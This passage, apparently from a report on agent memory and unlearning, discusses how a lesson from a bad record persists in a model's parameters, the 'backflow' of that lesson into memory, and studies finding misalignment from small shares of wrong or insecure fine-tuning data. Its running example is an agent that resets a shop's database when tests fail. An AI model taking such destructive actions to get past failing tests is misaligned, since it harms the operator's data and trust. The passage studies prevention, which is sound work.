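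Such a control is expensive for the same reason that retraining is. Researchers avoid this expense by fine-tuning a model on invented facts and using the model from before fine-tuning as the control. There is usually no never-exposed version to compare against when a model learned something during its original training.

Suppression may still be good enough. If the shop's model has stopped resetting databases and nobody will train it again, a hidden tendency that never appears does no harm. But suppression is hard to rely on in an agent that its developer updates every month, because further training could bring the tendency back.

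### When records become training data

Many developers fine-tune an agent's model on its stored experience so that the agent doesn't have to retrieve the same lessons each time. *ENGRAM* (2026) examines when the agent has learned enough for the records to be removed from its memory. It points out that completing the training is not enough, because a skill may have contributed no usable training examples, or the model may still rely on the retrieved advice. The system therefore checks each skill before removing any records, and keeps the records of skills that have not passed. The check has to exclude retrieved examples, which would hide what the model itself had learned.

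The same check can show whether the lesson from a bad record remains after the record is erased. Suppose the shop's developer fine-tunes the model on a year of tasks marked as successful, including several database resets. The operator then discovers the error and erases the record with all its summaries and copies. If the agent, with its memory switched off, still resets the database when the tests fail, the operator erased the record too late to keep the lesson out of the model's parameters.

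The lesson can then return to the store when the agent writes up its next reset. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls this backflow and proposes removing information from the memory and the parameters together. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* similarly sets two conditions for forgetting. The information can hardly be recovered by any permitted route, including the parameters, the memory store, derived memories and tools, and the agent's other abilities change by no more than a set limit.

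Prevention depends on what goes into the training set. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three quarters of the code was insecure. The internal component linked to dubious characters was already more active with 5 per cent bad data. Dubiński and colleagues also found misaligned answers with 5 per cent insecure code when a coding cue was present. In Xiong and colleagues' health-records experiment, more than half of the records the coarse judge accepted were wrong. Honest mistakes may well do less damage than deliberately harmful advice, but a store with that many errors is not safe to train on.

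A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works alongside it. *ENGRAM* allows for adapters that need separate approval. If each month's experience has its own adapter, trained on the original model, the developer can discard the one trained on the reset advice and train a new one from the remaining records. This is retraining from scratch on a scale that a shop could afford, but it requires a log of which records went into each adapter.

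Even then, the agent will have written new records while the faulty adapter was in use. Some of them may contain the reset lesson without any link to the original record, so the operator would have to treat everything the agent wrote in that period as possibly derived from that record.
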